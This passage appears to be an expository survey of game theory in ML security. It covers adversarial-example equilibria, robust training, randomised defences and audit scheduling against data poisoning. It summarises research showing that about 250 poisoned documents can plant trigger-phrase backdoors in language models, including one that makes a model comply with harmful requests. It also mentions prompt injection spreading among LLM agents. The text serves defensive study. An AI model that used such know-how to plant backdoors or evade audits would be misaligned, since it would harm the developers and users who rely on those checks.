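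The success rates are also hard to interpret. In one equilibrium with the ramp pattern, the network classifies 96.9% of the triggered images correctly after cleaning, yet the recorded attack success rate on them is 10.3%. Misclassified images can account for at most 3.1 percentage points of that rate, so most of the "successes" must be genuine 3s that the network recognised, although the paper's definition excludes them. About a tenth of MNIST digits are 3s, so a network with no backdoor would score roughly 0.10, and small differences between the games' values are weak evidence of which side is ahead.

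### A measured game with 181 classifiers

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, used a much larger set of measurements, with nine attacks and 181 image classifiers. Their attacker cannot query the target, so it crafts adversarial examples on a stand-in model and hopes that they also fool the target. Each side chooses between ordinary models and "defended" ones, which their makers have hardened against such examples. For one attack, VNI-FGSM, on photographs from the ImageNet collection, the targets made these errors:

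| Attacker's stand-in | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

At equilibrium the defender uses an ordinary model 21.53% of the time, and the error rate is 36.07%. Always using a defended model would give 36.41%, so randomising lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. When the attacker can also choose among all nine attacks, the ordinary model's share falls to 11.73% and the improvement shrinks to 0.18 points.

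The defender sometimes uses an unprotected model because the payoff counts every misread image, including those the model would have misread without an attack. Defended models make more of these mistakes, misreading 28.34% of images compared with 24.22% for undefended models. If the payoff counted only the errors that the attack adds, the defended target would do better against both stand-ins (1.67 points versus 33.94, and 8.07 versus 10.62), and the defender would always use it. Counting all errors is reasonable for a company that cares about overall accuracy, but the recommendation to randomise then comes from the extra errors that the defence causes on ordinary images.

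The study also measured the effect of leaving a row out of a table. Earlier benchmarks had let attackers use only ordinary stand-ins. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the best such attack raised the error rate of defended models by 4.61 points, while the best attack with a defended stand-in raised it by 17.19 points.

### Sampling error

The ImageNet figures come from 5,000 images. For a single model with an error rate of 36%, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.7 points, twice the gain from randomising. Averaging over many models removes some of this noise, but not the part that comes from testing them all on the same images. The qualitative result is also fragile, because the defender randomises only if the ordinary model does better than the defended one against a defended stand-in. It does better by 1.57 points on ImageNet but worse by 0.35 points on CIFAR-10,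 where the solution for this attack is always to use the defended model.

In a zero-sum game, if no entry is wrong by more than τ, the true worst case of the calculated mixture is at most τ above the calculated one, since an average of such entries is also wrong by at most τ. Compared with the best mixture for the true table, the defender loses at most 2τ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a sufficient number of independent attempts per entry. For K entries and a probability δ that any of them is off by more than τ, it is

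n = ln(2K/δ) / (2τ²)

With τ at 5 points and δ at 5%, a table of two filters and three attacks needs about 1,100 attempts per entry, or 6,600 in all. A table of fifty filters and a thousand attacks needs about 2,900 per entry, or 145 million in all. Attempts are also often not independent. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, attackers did better when they could reuse strategies that had worked on earlier test cases.

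Not every entry needs this precision. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, prove a sharper bound. If q_j is the attacker's calculated probability of using attack j and e_ij is the error in the defender's payoff, then the defender can gain by switching strategy at most

2 × max over i of Σ_j q_j |e_ij|

plus any error left by the solver. A matching bound for the attacker weights errors by the defender's probabilities. The entries that matter are therefore those for every attack against the defences in use, and for every defence against the attacks in use. In a table of 21 by 21 strategies where each player uses two, that is 80 entries out of 441. If each player uses twelve, it is 360, and measuring selectively saves little.

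Their method simulates the entries that seem to matter most and predicts the others from earlier measurements. On one synthetic game, it used 256 simulation runs and reached an exploitability of 2.4% of the payoff range, against 11.3% for measuring randomly chosen entries. Simulating the whole table took 784 runs and did no better. On a second game, about dividing soldiers among battlefields, full simulation reached an exploitability of 4.5%, against 8.2% for their method.

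A company without such a method should still measure the chosen mixture again on fresh attempts before quoting its worst case, because the linear program gives more weight to a filter whose measured attack success rates were low by luck.

### Games that are not zero-sum

Lanier and colleagues also built a game set in a network of language-model agents. The attacker uses prompt injection, and a subverted agent can pass the injected instructions to others. The defender can audit, re-prompt, reset or isolate agents. The players value outcomes differently, so this is a general-sum game and the linear program above no longer finds its equilibria. For a table of seven strategies a side, the researchers could use support enumeration, which goes through the sets of strategies each player might use and checks whether suitable probabilities exist. There are at most 127² = 16,129 pairs of sets to check,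 but with 21 strategies a side there are more than four trillion.

Better algorithms exist, but none is known to be fast on every general-sum game. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of other problems that seem hard. Some researchers avoid the difficulty by shrinking the game. *A Game Between the Defender and the Attacker* (2025), on watermarks that identify a stolen model, limits each side to two choices and sets each player's probabilities so that the other is indifferent between its options.

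A general-sum game may also have several equilibria with different results, and a defender who plays one of them has no guarantee if the attacker plays another. The double oracle bounds also fail because they depend on the minimax theorem. The calculation is easier for a defender who can commit first and knows the attacker's payoffs, who solves one linear program for each attack. A defender who doesn't know those payoffs can still use the original linear program, with the defender's own losses as the entries.

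## Deciding whether a classifier should randomise

In the two-filter game, picking a filter at random cut the worst case from 50% to 35%. The developer of an image classifier could try the same by training several networks and picking one at random for each image. Most developers instead train a single network to withstand attacks. Whether randomising improves on that depends on which classifiers are available, what resources an attack requires and how often an attacker can try.

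### Training one network against an attacker

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote robust training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and θ stands for the network's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over images. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, usually those that alter each colour value by at most a small ε. The defender commits to θ, and the attacker then chooses a change for each image separately.

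Training repeats two nested steps:

1. Inner step: keep θ fixed and search for the change δ that raises the loss most on each image. The usual search, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point in S and takes small steps that raise the loss. Whenever a step leaves S, it moves the image back to the nearest permitted one.
2. Outer step: adjust θ slightly to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels.

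If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no permitted change can fool the network on it. But gradient search finds only local maxima, so it may miss the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the local maxima had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better. This evidence covers only gradient-based attackers and does not rule out a rare, much more damaging change.

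A weak inner search can ruin adversarial training. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) trained a network against a single-step attack. The trained network classified 94% of images correctly under that attack, more than the 75% it managed on unaltered images, but only 1.5% under a ten-step attack. Researchers are still trying to stabilise single-step training because it takes little computation. The method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) avoided this collapse in accuracy under stronger attacks in only half its runs without an added safeguard, and in all four runs with one.

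### Robust image classification in 2026

The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on the small images of CIFAR-10 classified 46% of them correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, the most widely used leaderboard, now reaches 75.28% when the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On ImageNet's photographs, where the limit is 4, the best network reaches 62.12%.

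This robustness lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The leading robust networks correctly classify 93.6% of unaltered images on CIFAR-10 and 78.8% on ImageNet, compared with 99.5% and 91% for the best networks without such training. Some of that difference comes from comparing networks of different designs. Bunzel compared the 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary ones of the same design and found that the robust ones were 8.5 points less accurate on average. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so either progress has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting.

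Part of the remaining error may be unavoidable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would level off near 90% no matter how much computing power developers used. People also score about 90% on these images, because roughly one in ten of the images no longer fits its label.

All these figures concern small changes to individual pixels. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two of four robust ImageNet networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices about half the time on images built to make it disagree with another. The four had to average 50%, because exactly one network in each pair agrees with any given choice. Testing 17 other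 robust networks on the same images gives a better comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### Two classifiers and a coin

With a quarter or more of attacked images still misread, there is room for randomising to help. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give an example small enough to work by hand. Every data point lies on a line. Half the points have the label −1 and sit at 0. The other half have the label +1 and sit at −1 or 1, equally often. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers, each of which answers +1 when its score is positive and −1 when it is negative:

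- f₁(x) = −x − 1/2, which answers +1 to the left of −1/2
- f₂(x) = x − 1/2, which answers +1 to the right of 1/2

Without an attack, f₁ misclassifies only the points at 1, a quarter of the total, and f₂ misclassifies only those at −1. An attacker can make f₁ misclassify every point by moving the points at 0 to −1, where f₁ outputs +1, and the points at −1 to 0, where it outputs −1. The points at 1 are already misclassified. The adversarial risk of f₁ (its error rate under the most damaging attack) is therefore 1, and by symmetry so is that of f₂.

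Now suppose the defender tosses a coin for each point to choose between f₁ and f₂. Both output −1 at 0, so the attacker can still move all the +1 points there and have them misclassified. But no position on the line makes both classifiers output +1, so the attacker has to move each −1 point from 0 either left, which fools only f₁, or right, which fools only f₂. Each move succeeds half the time, and the adversarial risk is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

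| Defender's choice | Points at 0 move left | Points at 0 move right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| f₂ | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Each half the time | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The attacker also needs to randomise. If it always moves the points at 0 to the right, a defender who notices can use f₁ every time and cut the risk to 1/2. If the attacker tosses a coin to move each point left or right, f₁, f₂ and every mixture of them have a risk of 3/4. The two players' coin tosses therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

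But the example leaves out a classifier that always answers −1. This classifier gets every −1 point right and every +1 point wrong wherever the attacker moves them, so its risk is 1/2 under any attack. The 3/4 was the value of a game in which the defender had only two classifiers. No classifier, random or not, can do better than 1/2, because the attacker can leave the −1 points at 0 and move the +1 points there too, making them indistinguishable.

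The defender could have built the constant classifier by averaging the scores of the other two, which gives ((−x − 1/2) + (x − 1/2))/2 = −1/2, a negative score everywhere. In this example, averaging the classifiers works better than drawing one of them at random. But averaging is not a general remedy, since researchers have broken many defences that combine networks by voting.

When nobody attacks, always answering −1 is wrong half the time, while the coin toss is wrong only a quarter of the time. If the attacker can reach a randomly chosen share q of the points, the coin toss has an error rate of 1/4 + q/2, which is below 1/2 as long as q is below 1/2. A developer who expects few attacks might therefore prefer the mixture. However many attacks they expect, developers should compare the mixture with the best single classifier they could train, as well as with the ones it contains.

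### When an equilibrium exists

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, proved a more general result in favour of randomising. In their game, the attacker incurs a small penalty for each point it moves, or for how far it moves the point. This penalty could represent the cost of queries or the risk of detection. They showed that the game has no pure equilibrium (one in which neither side randomises).

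The proof concerns the points near the boundary between the classifier's two answers. An attacker who is penalised for moving points moves one only if that changes the classifier's answer. So the attacker moves all the +1 points close to the boundary across it, but leaves any −1 points in the same strip where they are, because the classifier already misjudges them. The strip now contains only −1 points, so the defender would do better to answer −1 there. Once the defender does so, the old attack is no longer the best one. Whatever classifier the defender picks, one side can always do better by changing.

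Pinot and colleagues also proved that randomising between the original classifier and a second one, the best response to the attack on the original, lowers the adversarial risk after subtracting the attacker's penalties. When the attacker is penalised for each point it changes, the proof requires using the original most of the time, with a probability above 90% if the penalty is 0.1. The theorem does not quantify the improvement.

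It was still unknown whether the game has an equilibrium when both sides may randomise. A year later, Meunier and colleagues answered this for attackers who face no penalty for attacking. If the loss is bounded and satisfies a mild continuity condition, the defender can get as close as desired to the value of the game by mixing classifiers. With a finite list of classifiers, an exact equilibrium exists. The theorem doesn't imply that a mixture beats the best single classifier, and they note that a single classifier is enough when the classes are far enough apart.

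In their experiments on CIFAR-10, mixtures of two to four networks beat one robustly trained network by just over one percentage point. Training two networks took about four times as long as training one, and four took twelve times as long. Mądry and colleagues had found that larger networks withstand attacks better, so a developer with that much computing power should also try a single larger network.

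### Training that may never settle

The two steps of robust training resemble the company that keeps switching filters, and they can cycle in the same way. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, study a classifier that adds up weighted features and predicts the label from the sign of the total. Suppose one feature averages 0.01 for points labelled +1 and −0.01 for points labelled −1, and the attacker can shift it by 0.02. The classifier retrains fully after each attack:

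1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker shifts it against the label, so that it averages −0.01 for +1 points and 0.01 for −1 points.
2. After retraining on these points, the classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker shifts the original points the other way, and the averages become 0.03 and −0.03.
3. After retraining again, the weight is positive, and the cycle starts over.

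Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if there are enough such features and a strong enough penalty on large weights. Yet the game has a pure equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores all the features the attacker can reverse. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01. The feature then averages zero for both labels, so the classifier gains nothing by using it. Alternating training doesn't find this attack because its attacker always shifts the feature by the full 0.02.

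In a test on artificial data with about 2,000 weak features and one reliable feature that matched the label 70% of the time, alternating training produced a classifier that was right on every unaltered point but wrong on every point under attack. Training instead on an objective that directly included the formula for the worst attack produced a classifier that was right 70% of the time with or without an attack.

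Real training may suffer less from this problem. In distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, the two methods were about equally robust when the classifier took one small step after each attack, but alternating training became worse with each additional step. Developers who follow Mądry and colleagues usually take one step per batch. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) points out that equilibrium analyses of robust training, including this one, rely on very simple models and data.

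Balcan's pure equilibrium is consistent with Pinot's theorem, because Balcan's attacker faces no penalty for altering points and does so even when this cannot change the classifier's answer. Pinot and colleagues describe a case in which removing the penalty also leads to a pure equilibrium, because the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary and the best boundary stays where it was. The case for randomising therefore depends partly on whether attackers face a penalty, and most real attackers do.

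The games also use different payoffs. Balcan and colleagues use a convex loss, which means that the average of two settings never has a higher loss than the average of their losses. Meunier and colleagues prove that randomising gains nothing when the loss is convex and the defender may average any two classifiers. However, the defender cares about the number of errors, which is not convex.

### The attacker needs a different objective

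A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so the error rate gives no useful gradient to optimise. Developers instead use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. With suitable scaling, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so a defender who lowers it also limits the error. Robey and colleagues argue that it is a poor objective for the attacker, who can raise the bound without causing any errors.

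Their example has ten classes. On one altered image, the network gives 11% to the correct label and at most 10% to any other, so its answer is still right, but the cross-entropy is −ln 0.11 = 2.21. On another, it gives 49% to the correct label and 51% to a wrong one, so its answer is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only −ln 0.49 = 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first image, which the network classifies correctly, and the defender then trains against it.

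Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker take each wrong label in turn and maximise its margin, which is its score minus the correct label's score. The attack works if the largest margin the attacker finds is above zero, and no permitted change fools the network if the true maximum is zero or less. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the images the attacker finds. Because the two sides optimise different quantities, the game is no longer zero-sum, and theorems about zero-sum games don't automatically apply to the training.

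In practice the margin attacker helps mainly late in training. Networks trained in the usual way often become less robust if training continues too long, a problem called robust overfitting. In the CIFAR-10 tests, their accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 46.7% at its best to 39.9% at the end of training, while with the margin attacker it fell only from 45.7% to 45.4%. A developer who saves the network at its best point gets about the same robustness from either method.

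The argument also does not invalidate the guarantee that Mądry and colleagues described, since a worst-case loss near zero still rules out errors. But networks that misread a quarter of attacked images have a worst-case loss far above zero.

### Averaging over the randomness

A randomised defence can look strong because its changing answers disrupt the attacker's search. Attackers get around this by estimating a change's average effect on the network over many draws, or calculating it exactly if they know the networks and their probabilities. They then search for the change with the best average result. The 3/4 in the coin example already allows for such an attacker, so averaging doesn't undo a gain calculated this way, though it can undo one measured against a weaker attack.

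Pinot and colleagues used averaging when they tested a mixture on CIFAR-10. The mixture used a robustly trained network 80% of the time and otherwise used a network trained in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made against the robust one. They report that the mixture was right 55% of the time under attack, compared with 42% for a single robust network.

The 55% is doubtful. Suppose the attacker ignores the ordinary network, which is used a fifth of the time, and attacks only the robust one. If the robust network is right 42% of the time, as the single one was, the mixture can be right at most 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6% of the time, even if the ordinary network is always right. The attack in the test was therefore weaker than one that ignores the ordinary network. For another attack, at the largest permitted change, the same calculation gives at most 48%, but the reported figure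 is 53%. The averaging was exact, so the search probably missed more damaging changes.

### Repeated tries

A defence that redraws for every attempt also gives the attacker a new chance each time. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Against the mixture in the two-filter game, the attacker's chance of success rises from 35% on one attempt to 88% over five independent attempts and almost 99% over ten. If attempts against filter 2 alone are also independent, the attacker's chance rises from 50% to 97% over five. The mixture is still better after five attempts, but its advantage has shrunk from 15 percentage points to less than 9.

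A mixture of networks can do worse than a fixed classifier when an attacker can try repeatedly. A single network always gives the same answer to the same image, so an altered image that fails once will keep failing. Against a mixture, an altered image that fools any of the networks will eventually work. In the coin example, an attacker with five tries per point raises the error rate from 75% to 98%, while the classifier that always answers −1 stays at 50%. The mixture that Pinot and colleagues built may have the same weakness. The undefended network they tested got nothing right under attack. If the ordinary network in their mixture is as fragile, an attacker who targets it alone succeeds in at least 20% of tries and has at least a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

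The defender can limit this by keeping the same draw for each user, but attackers can open new accounts or work out which network they are querying. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, so it nearly always gives the same answer and largely avoids the problem.

How much repeated attempts matter depends on the kind of harm. Each message that gets past a spam filter does a little harm, so the operator should measure the average success rate, and a mixture that lowers it is worth having. If a single success does the damage, as when an assistant sends out a confidential forecast, the developer should judge the mixture by the chance that it fails at least once over all the attempts an attacker can make. In that case, randomising makes most sense where attempts are few or expensive, as with randomised audits, where the party under inspection usually cannot ask for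 another draw.

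## Spending limited audits on data, models and developers

A developer that buys training data from dozens of suppliers can rarely inspect all of it. If it always inspects the same suppliers, an attacker will plant poisoned data with one of the others. The developer therefore has a reason to choose suppliers at random, and to inspect some more often than others. Airport police and coast guards have the same problem with patrols, and some of them plan their routes with a model called the Stackelberg security game.

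### Two vendors and one audit

In a Stackelberg security game, the defender has a list of targets and too few resources to protect them all. The defender commits to a coverage probability for each target, which is the chance of protecting it on a given day. The attacker knows these probabilities but not the day's draw, and attacks one target. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, describe the standard version, in which each target has four payoffs. Two are the defender's and the attacker's payoffs if the defender covers the target, and the other two are their payoffs if not. With coverage probability c, an attack on the target gives the defender an average of

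c × (payoff if covered) + (1 − c) × (payoff if uncovered)

and the attacker's average has the same form. The payoffs do not depend on what else the defender covers, which keeps the game small. A defender with ten audits and 100 targets can place the audits in more than 17 trillion ways but has to estimate only 400 payoffs.

Suppose a developer buys data from vendors A and B and can afford one audit per delivery. Undetected poisoning costs 10 if it comes through A and 4 if it comes through B. An audit always finds the poison, which then costs nothing. The attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, so the game is zero-sum. If the developer audits A with probability p and otherwise audits B, the expected losses are:

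- attack through A: 10(1 − p)
- attack through B: 4p

They are equal at p = 5/7, where both are 2.86.

| Policy | Loss through A | Loss through B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always audit A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Audit each half the time | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Audit A with probability 5/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

The even split is worse than not randomising at all, because it treats the vendors as equally important.

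The same reasoning works for any number of vendors. If poisoning through vendor t costs L_t and the worst-case loss is v, the developer should audit t with probability 1 − v/L_t when L_t is above v, and never otherwise. The value of v is set so that these probabilities add up to the number of audits. A third vendor through which poisoning costs only 2 would get no audits, since an attacker can already do 2.86 of damage elsewhere. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) mentions a similar result by the risk analyst Vicki Bier, that a defender sometimes has to leave a target open to avoid driving attackers towards more valuable ones.

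### When the figures are wrong

How well the policy works depends on how accurately the developer estimated the losses. If poisoning through B actually causes a loss of 8, an attacker who knows this will use B, and a developer who audits A with probability 5/7 will lose 5.71 on average, twice what they expected. With the correct estimate, the developer would have audited A with probability 5/9 and lost 4.44 on average.

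Taylor and colleagues warn that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily. They tested a scheduling system at Los Angeles airport by multiplying the defender's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedule for two checkpoints changed slightly, and the schedules for one and three stayed the same. The test is mild because it raises all the losses by the same factor. In the vendor example, doing this would leave the 5/7 unchanged, but doubling the loss for B alone would make the policy poor.

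Audits can also miss poisoning. If they catch only 60% of it, the average loss is 10(1 − 0.6p) through A and 4(1 − 0.6(1 − p)) through B. These are equal only at p = 1, so the developer should always audit A, which leaves an average loss of 4. A second audit that always checks B would not help, because poisoning through A would still cause an average loss of 4. Choosing A or B at random with equal probability for the second audit would lower the worst-case average loss to 2.8, if a repeat audit of A has an independent 60% chance of finding what the first one missed.

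### How much poison an audit has to find

The catch rate depends on how much of a delivery the auditor reads and how much poison it contains. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how few poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models also trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

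The researchers chose gibberish, a fairly harmless result, because they could measure it during training. They found the same pattern in a more dangerous attack on fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The poisoned samples made a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed the request, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples and hardly on their share of the data. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

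An auditor who reads a random share f of a delivery has a chance of

1 − (1 − f)^250

of reading at least one of 250 poisoned documents. That chance reaches 60% at f = 0.37% and 95% at f = 1.2%. In a delivery of a million documents, the auditor has to read about 3,700 or 12,000 of them. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every poisoned document. One who recognises only one in ten has to read about ten times as many.

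The attacker needs about 250 documents however large the dataset is, while the auditor has to read 1.2% of it, so the auditor's work grows with the dataset. Deleting only the poisoned documents the auditor finds is impractical, since cutting 250 of them to 100 would mean reading 60% of the delivery. Finding one is therefore more useful as a reason to reject the whole delivery. This makes vendors, websites or individual annotators better targets for the game than single documents.

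The small number also undermines the assumption that an attacker picks one target. An attacker who can write 250 documents for one vendor can probably write 250 for each. The developer audits only one vendor, so the poison from the other gets through. If the developer audits A with probability 5/7, the expected loss is 2/7 × 10 + 5/7 × 4 = 5.71. Always auditing A is better against this attacker, because the loss is then 4. A developer should therefore estimate how many suppliers one attacker could reach before deciding to randomise.

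### The record at airports and ports

Los Angeles airport police began using a scheduling program called ARMOR in August 2007 to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints, and in November they began using it to assign dog patrols to terminals. Pita, Jain and colleagues, who built ARMOR, describe it in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*. They allowed for several types of attacker, from petty criminals to terrorists, and estimated the probability of each. They say ARMOR makes the best use of a fixed number of patrols if the payoffs are accurate, but does not provide perfect security.

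Taylor and colleagues reviewed the evidence that ARMOR worked. According to the model, three dog patrols scheduled by ARMOR protected the airport better than six placed uniformly at random. But that calculation used the same payoffs that ARMOR optimises, so it measures the benefit of weighting the terminals only if those payoffs are right. In laboratory games, paid volunteers chose targets with knowledge of the defender's probabilities that ranged from none to complete. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform random ones in every condition, though terrorists may behave differently from the volunteers.

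The airport's own records are harder to interpret. Police found firearms at seven checkpoint stops in January 2009. Before ARMOR, they ran a single checkpoint, kept it in one place all day and changed its location in a fixed sequence that attackers could learn. Afterwards they moved checkpoints during the day, and a bigger budget let them run several at once. More checkpoints would have found more guns under any schedule. Nobody could count the attacks ARMOR deterred either, because nobody knew how many would have happened without it.

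The US Federal Air Marshal Service has used a related program, IRIS, since 2009 to assign marshals to flights. The service evaluated IRIS internally but did not disclose the details. In simulations with real flight schedules and invented payoffs, uniform random assignment scored 19% lower than IRIS in the largest region tested.

*A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) compares patrols in the Port of Boston before and after April 2011, when the Coast Guard began scheduling them with a program called PROTECT. Before then, there were few patrols on one day of the week and many on another, and on some days crews visited valuable targets less often than minor ones. Both patterns disappeared after the Coast Guard adopted PROTECT. A Coast Guard team that plays the part of terrorists judged that deterrence had improved.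 Without any extra boats or staff, crews also began to report illegal activity in the port, which they had not done before. However, that team had meanwhile given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, so the new schedule may explain only part of the improvement.

PROTECT's users also had trouble recognising randomness. One noticed that over 60 test days the program had never started a patrol at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m., and asked whether it was broken. The result was normal, because 60 random draws from 24 equally likely starting hours leave about two of those hours unused on average. An audit manager who changes a random schedule to fill such gaps makes it easier to predict.

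Kim and colleagues write that these systems have saved the US government more than $100 million, citing two studies. One of them, *Retrospective Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (Farrow and von Winterfeldt, 2020), concludes that analysts who assume rational behaviour can put a value on a relative gain in security without knowing the absolute level, but that large uncertainties remain about how much the risk fell. The savings figure is therefore better read as a model's estimate than as a measured amount.

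Such schedules have proved practical and less predictable than the ones they replaced, but the evidence doesn't establish how many attacks they prevented. AI developers can measure their catch rate more easily than airports can. Sending mock attackers past armed police is dangerous, but a developer can slip harmless marked samples into a vendor's delivery and count how many its auditors find. This directly estimates the catch rate for poison that resembles the marked samples.

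### Three proposals for AI oversight

Kim and colleagues propose using security games at three stages of a language model's life cycle. They set out a research programme and report no experiments.

Their first proposal concerns the feedback data developers use to train models, in which human annotators judge which of two answers is better. Attackers can pose as annotators, and Kim and colleagues cite work in which poisoning 1–5% of these judgments noticeably shifted a model's answers. If 1% of 100,000 judgments are poisoned, a random sample of 300 will very probably include at least one. Recognising a poisoned judgment is harder, because it can look like an honest difference of opinion. Kim and colleagues suggest having several annotators judge the same item, and rechecking most often the judgments that most affect the model. They leave open how to estimate that effect and how to deal with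 annotators who collude.

As with the email filter, the developer moves first if it sets its audit policy before the data arrives and attackers can learn the policy. This is true even though the poison is in the data before anyone audits it.

The second proposal is for evaluators, who look for dangerous behaviour before a model is released. The targets are areas of use such as coding, medicine and law, and the resources are human experts and weaker language models. Errors may be more common in coding but do more harm in medicine. The evaluators use the game to decide how much effort to give each area, then red-team each area within that limit. However, some failures do not fit into one area, such as those that arise only when a model combines several tools.

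The third proposal is about deployment, where a company has to decide which of its models handles each task, and some models are cheaper or less reliable than others. The targets are the tasks, and attackers look for those that the company has given to a weak model. Kim and colleagues note that the company would have to learn the risks while the system runs, and that these risks may shift quickly.

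In the last two proposals, the "attacker" can also stand for accidental failures. That changes the best policy, because accidents do not adapt to the audit policy. If contamination in the vendor example were accidental and equally likely at A and B, always auditing A would lose 2 on average, while the 5/7 policy would still lose 2.86. For accidents, the developer should estimate how often each kind occurs and audit where doing so prevents the most harm.

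### Attackers who see part of the policy or reply imperfectly

Few outsiders will know that a developer audits vendor A exactly 71% of the time. But Kim and colleagues argue that attackers can often learn part of the policy, such as which annotators tend to have their work rechecked, and that planning for a well-informed attacker is the cautious choice. In the vendor game, planning this way does not leave the developer worse off, because the game is zero-sum.

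In many security games, including ones that aren't zero-sum, the defender can choose a strategy without knowing whether attackers are watching. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) proved this in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* for games where a patrol that can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. In these games, the defender's best strategy to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy.

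As in the two-filter game, the draw has to stay secret. If it always leaks, the expected loss doubles to 5.71. If it leaks with probability r, the expected loss is 2.86(1 + r), which exceeds the loss of 4 from always auditing A once r is above 40%. A developer whose vendors see its audit schedule may therefore do better to audit A every time.

Attackers may also make mistakes. PROTECT uses a quantal response model, in which attackers choose better targets more often but not always. If U(t) is the attacker's expected payoff from target t, the probability of attacking it is

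e^(λU(t)) / Σ e^(λU(s)), with the sum over all targets s

At λ = 0 the attacker picks a target at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. An and colleagues used λ = 1.5 after asking Coast Guard experts about a plausible range. They tested the model on volunteers in an online game with eight targets and three guards, using seven sets of payoffs. In all seven, schedules based on quantal response did better than schedules that assumed a perfectly rational attacker, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

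The gain from exploiting an attacker's mistakes can be small. In the vendor example with λ = 0.5, the best policy audits A about 78% of the time and lowers the loss from 2.86 to 2.76. If the attacker is fully rational, the loss under that policy is 3.12. Automated attackers that try many targets and keep the best may make fewer mistakes than volunteers, so a developer who relies on attackers' mistakes should have evidence that they make them.

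The auditors' errors may matter more. When An and colleagues simulated patrols that departed from the schedule, the schedule that assumed a quantal response attacker did better than the one that assumed a rational attacker, for every λ they tried. A worst-case schedule typically leaves several targets equally attractive, so a lapse at any one of them makes it the best target. In the vendor example, if staff shortages cut the audits of A from 71% to 61%, the loss rises to 3.86, almost as high as without randomising.

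### Developers as the inspected party

When a regulator inspects a developer, the regulator is the defender and the "attack" is the developer's decision to skip a costly safeguard. An and colleagues place such inspection games, which researchers have also applied to arms control, in the same family as security games.

Suppose skipping a safeguard saves a developer $2 million, the fine is $10 million and an audit detects half of violations. If the regulator audits with probability q, the expected fine is q × 0.5 × $10 million. Complying is at least as cheap as skipping if

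5q ≥ 2, so q ≥ 40%

In general, the audit probability must be at least the saving divided by the product of the detection rate and the fine. If skipping saved $6 million, the required probability would be 120%, so no amount of auditing would be enough. The regulator would need a larger fine or better audits.

A regulator that audits slightly more than 40% of the time gets full compliance, provided that developers believe it will keep auditing at that rate. But once every developer complies, audits cost money and find nothing, so a regulator free to decide each year would stop auditing. Developers would then start skipping the safeguard again.

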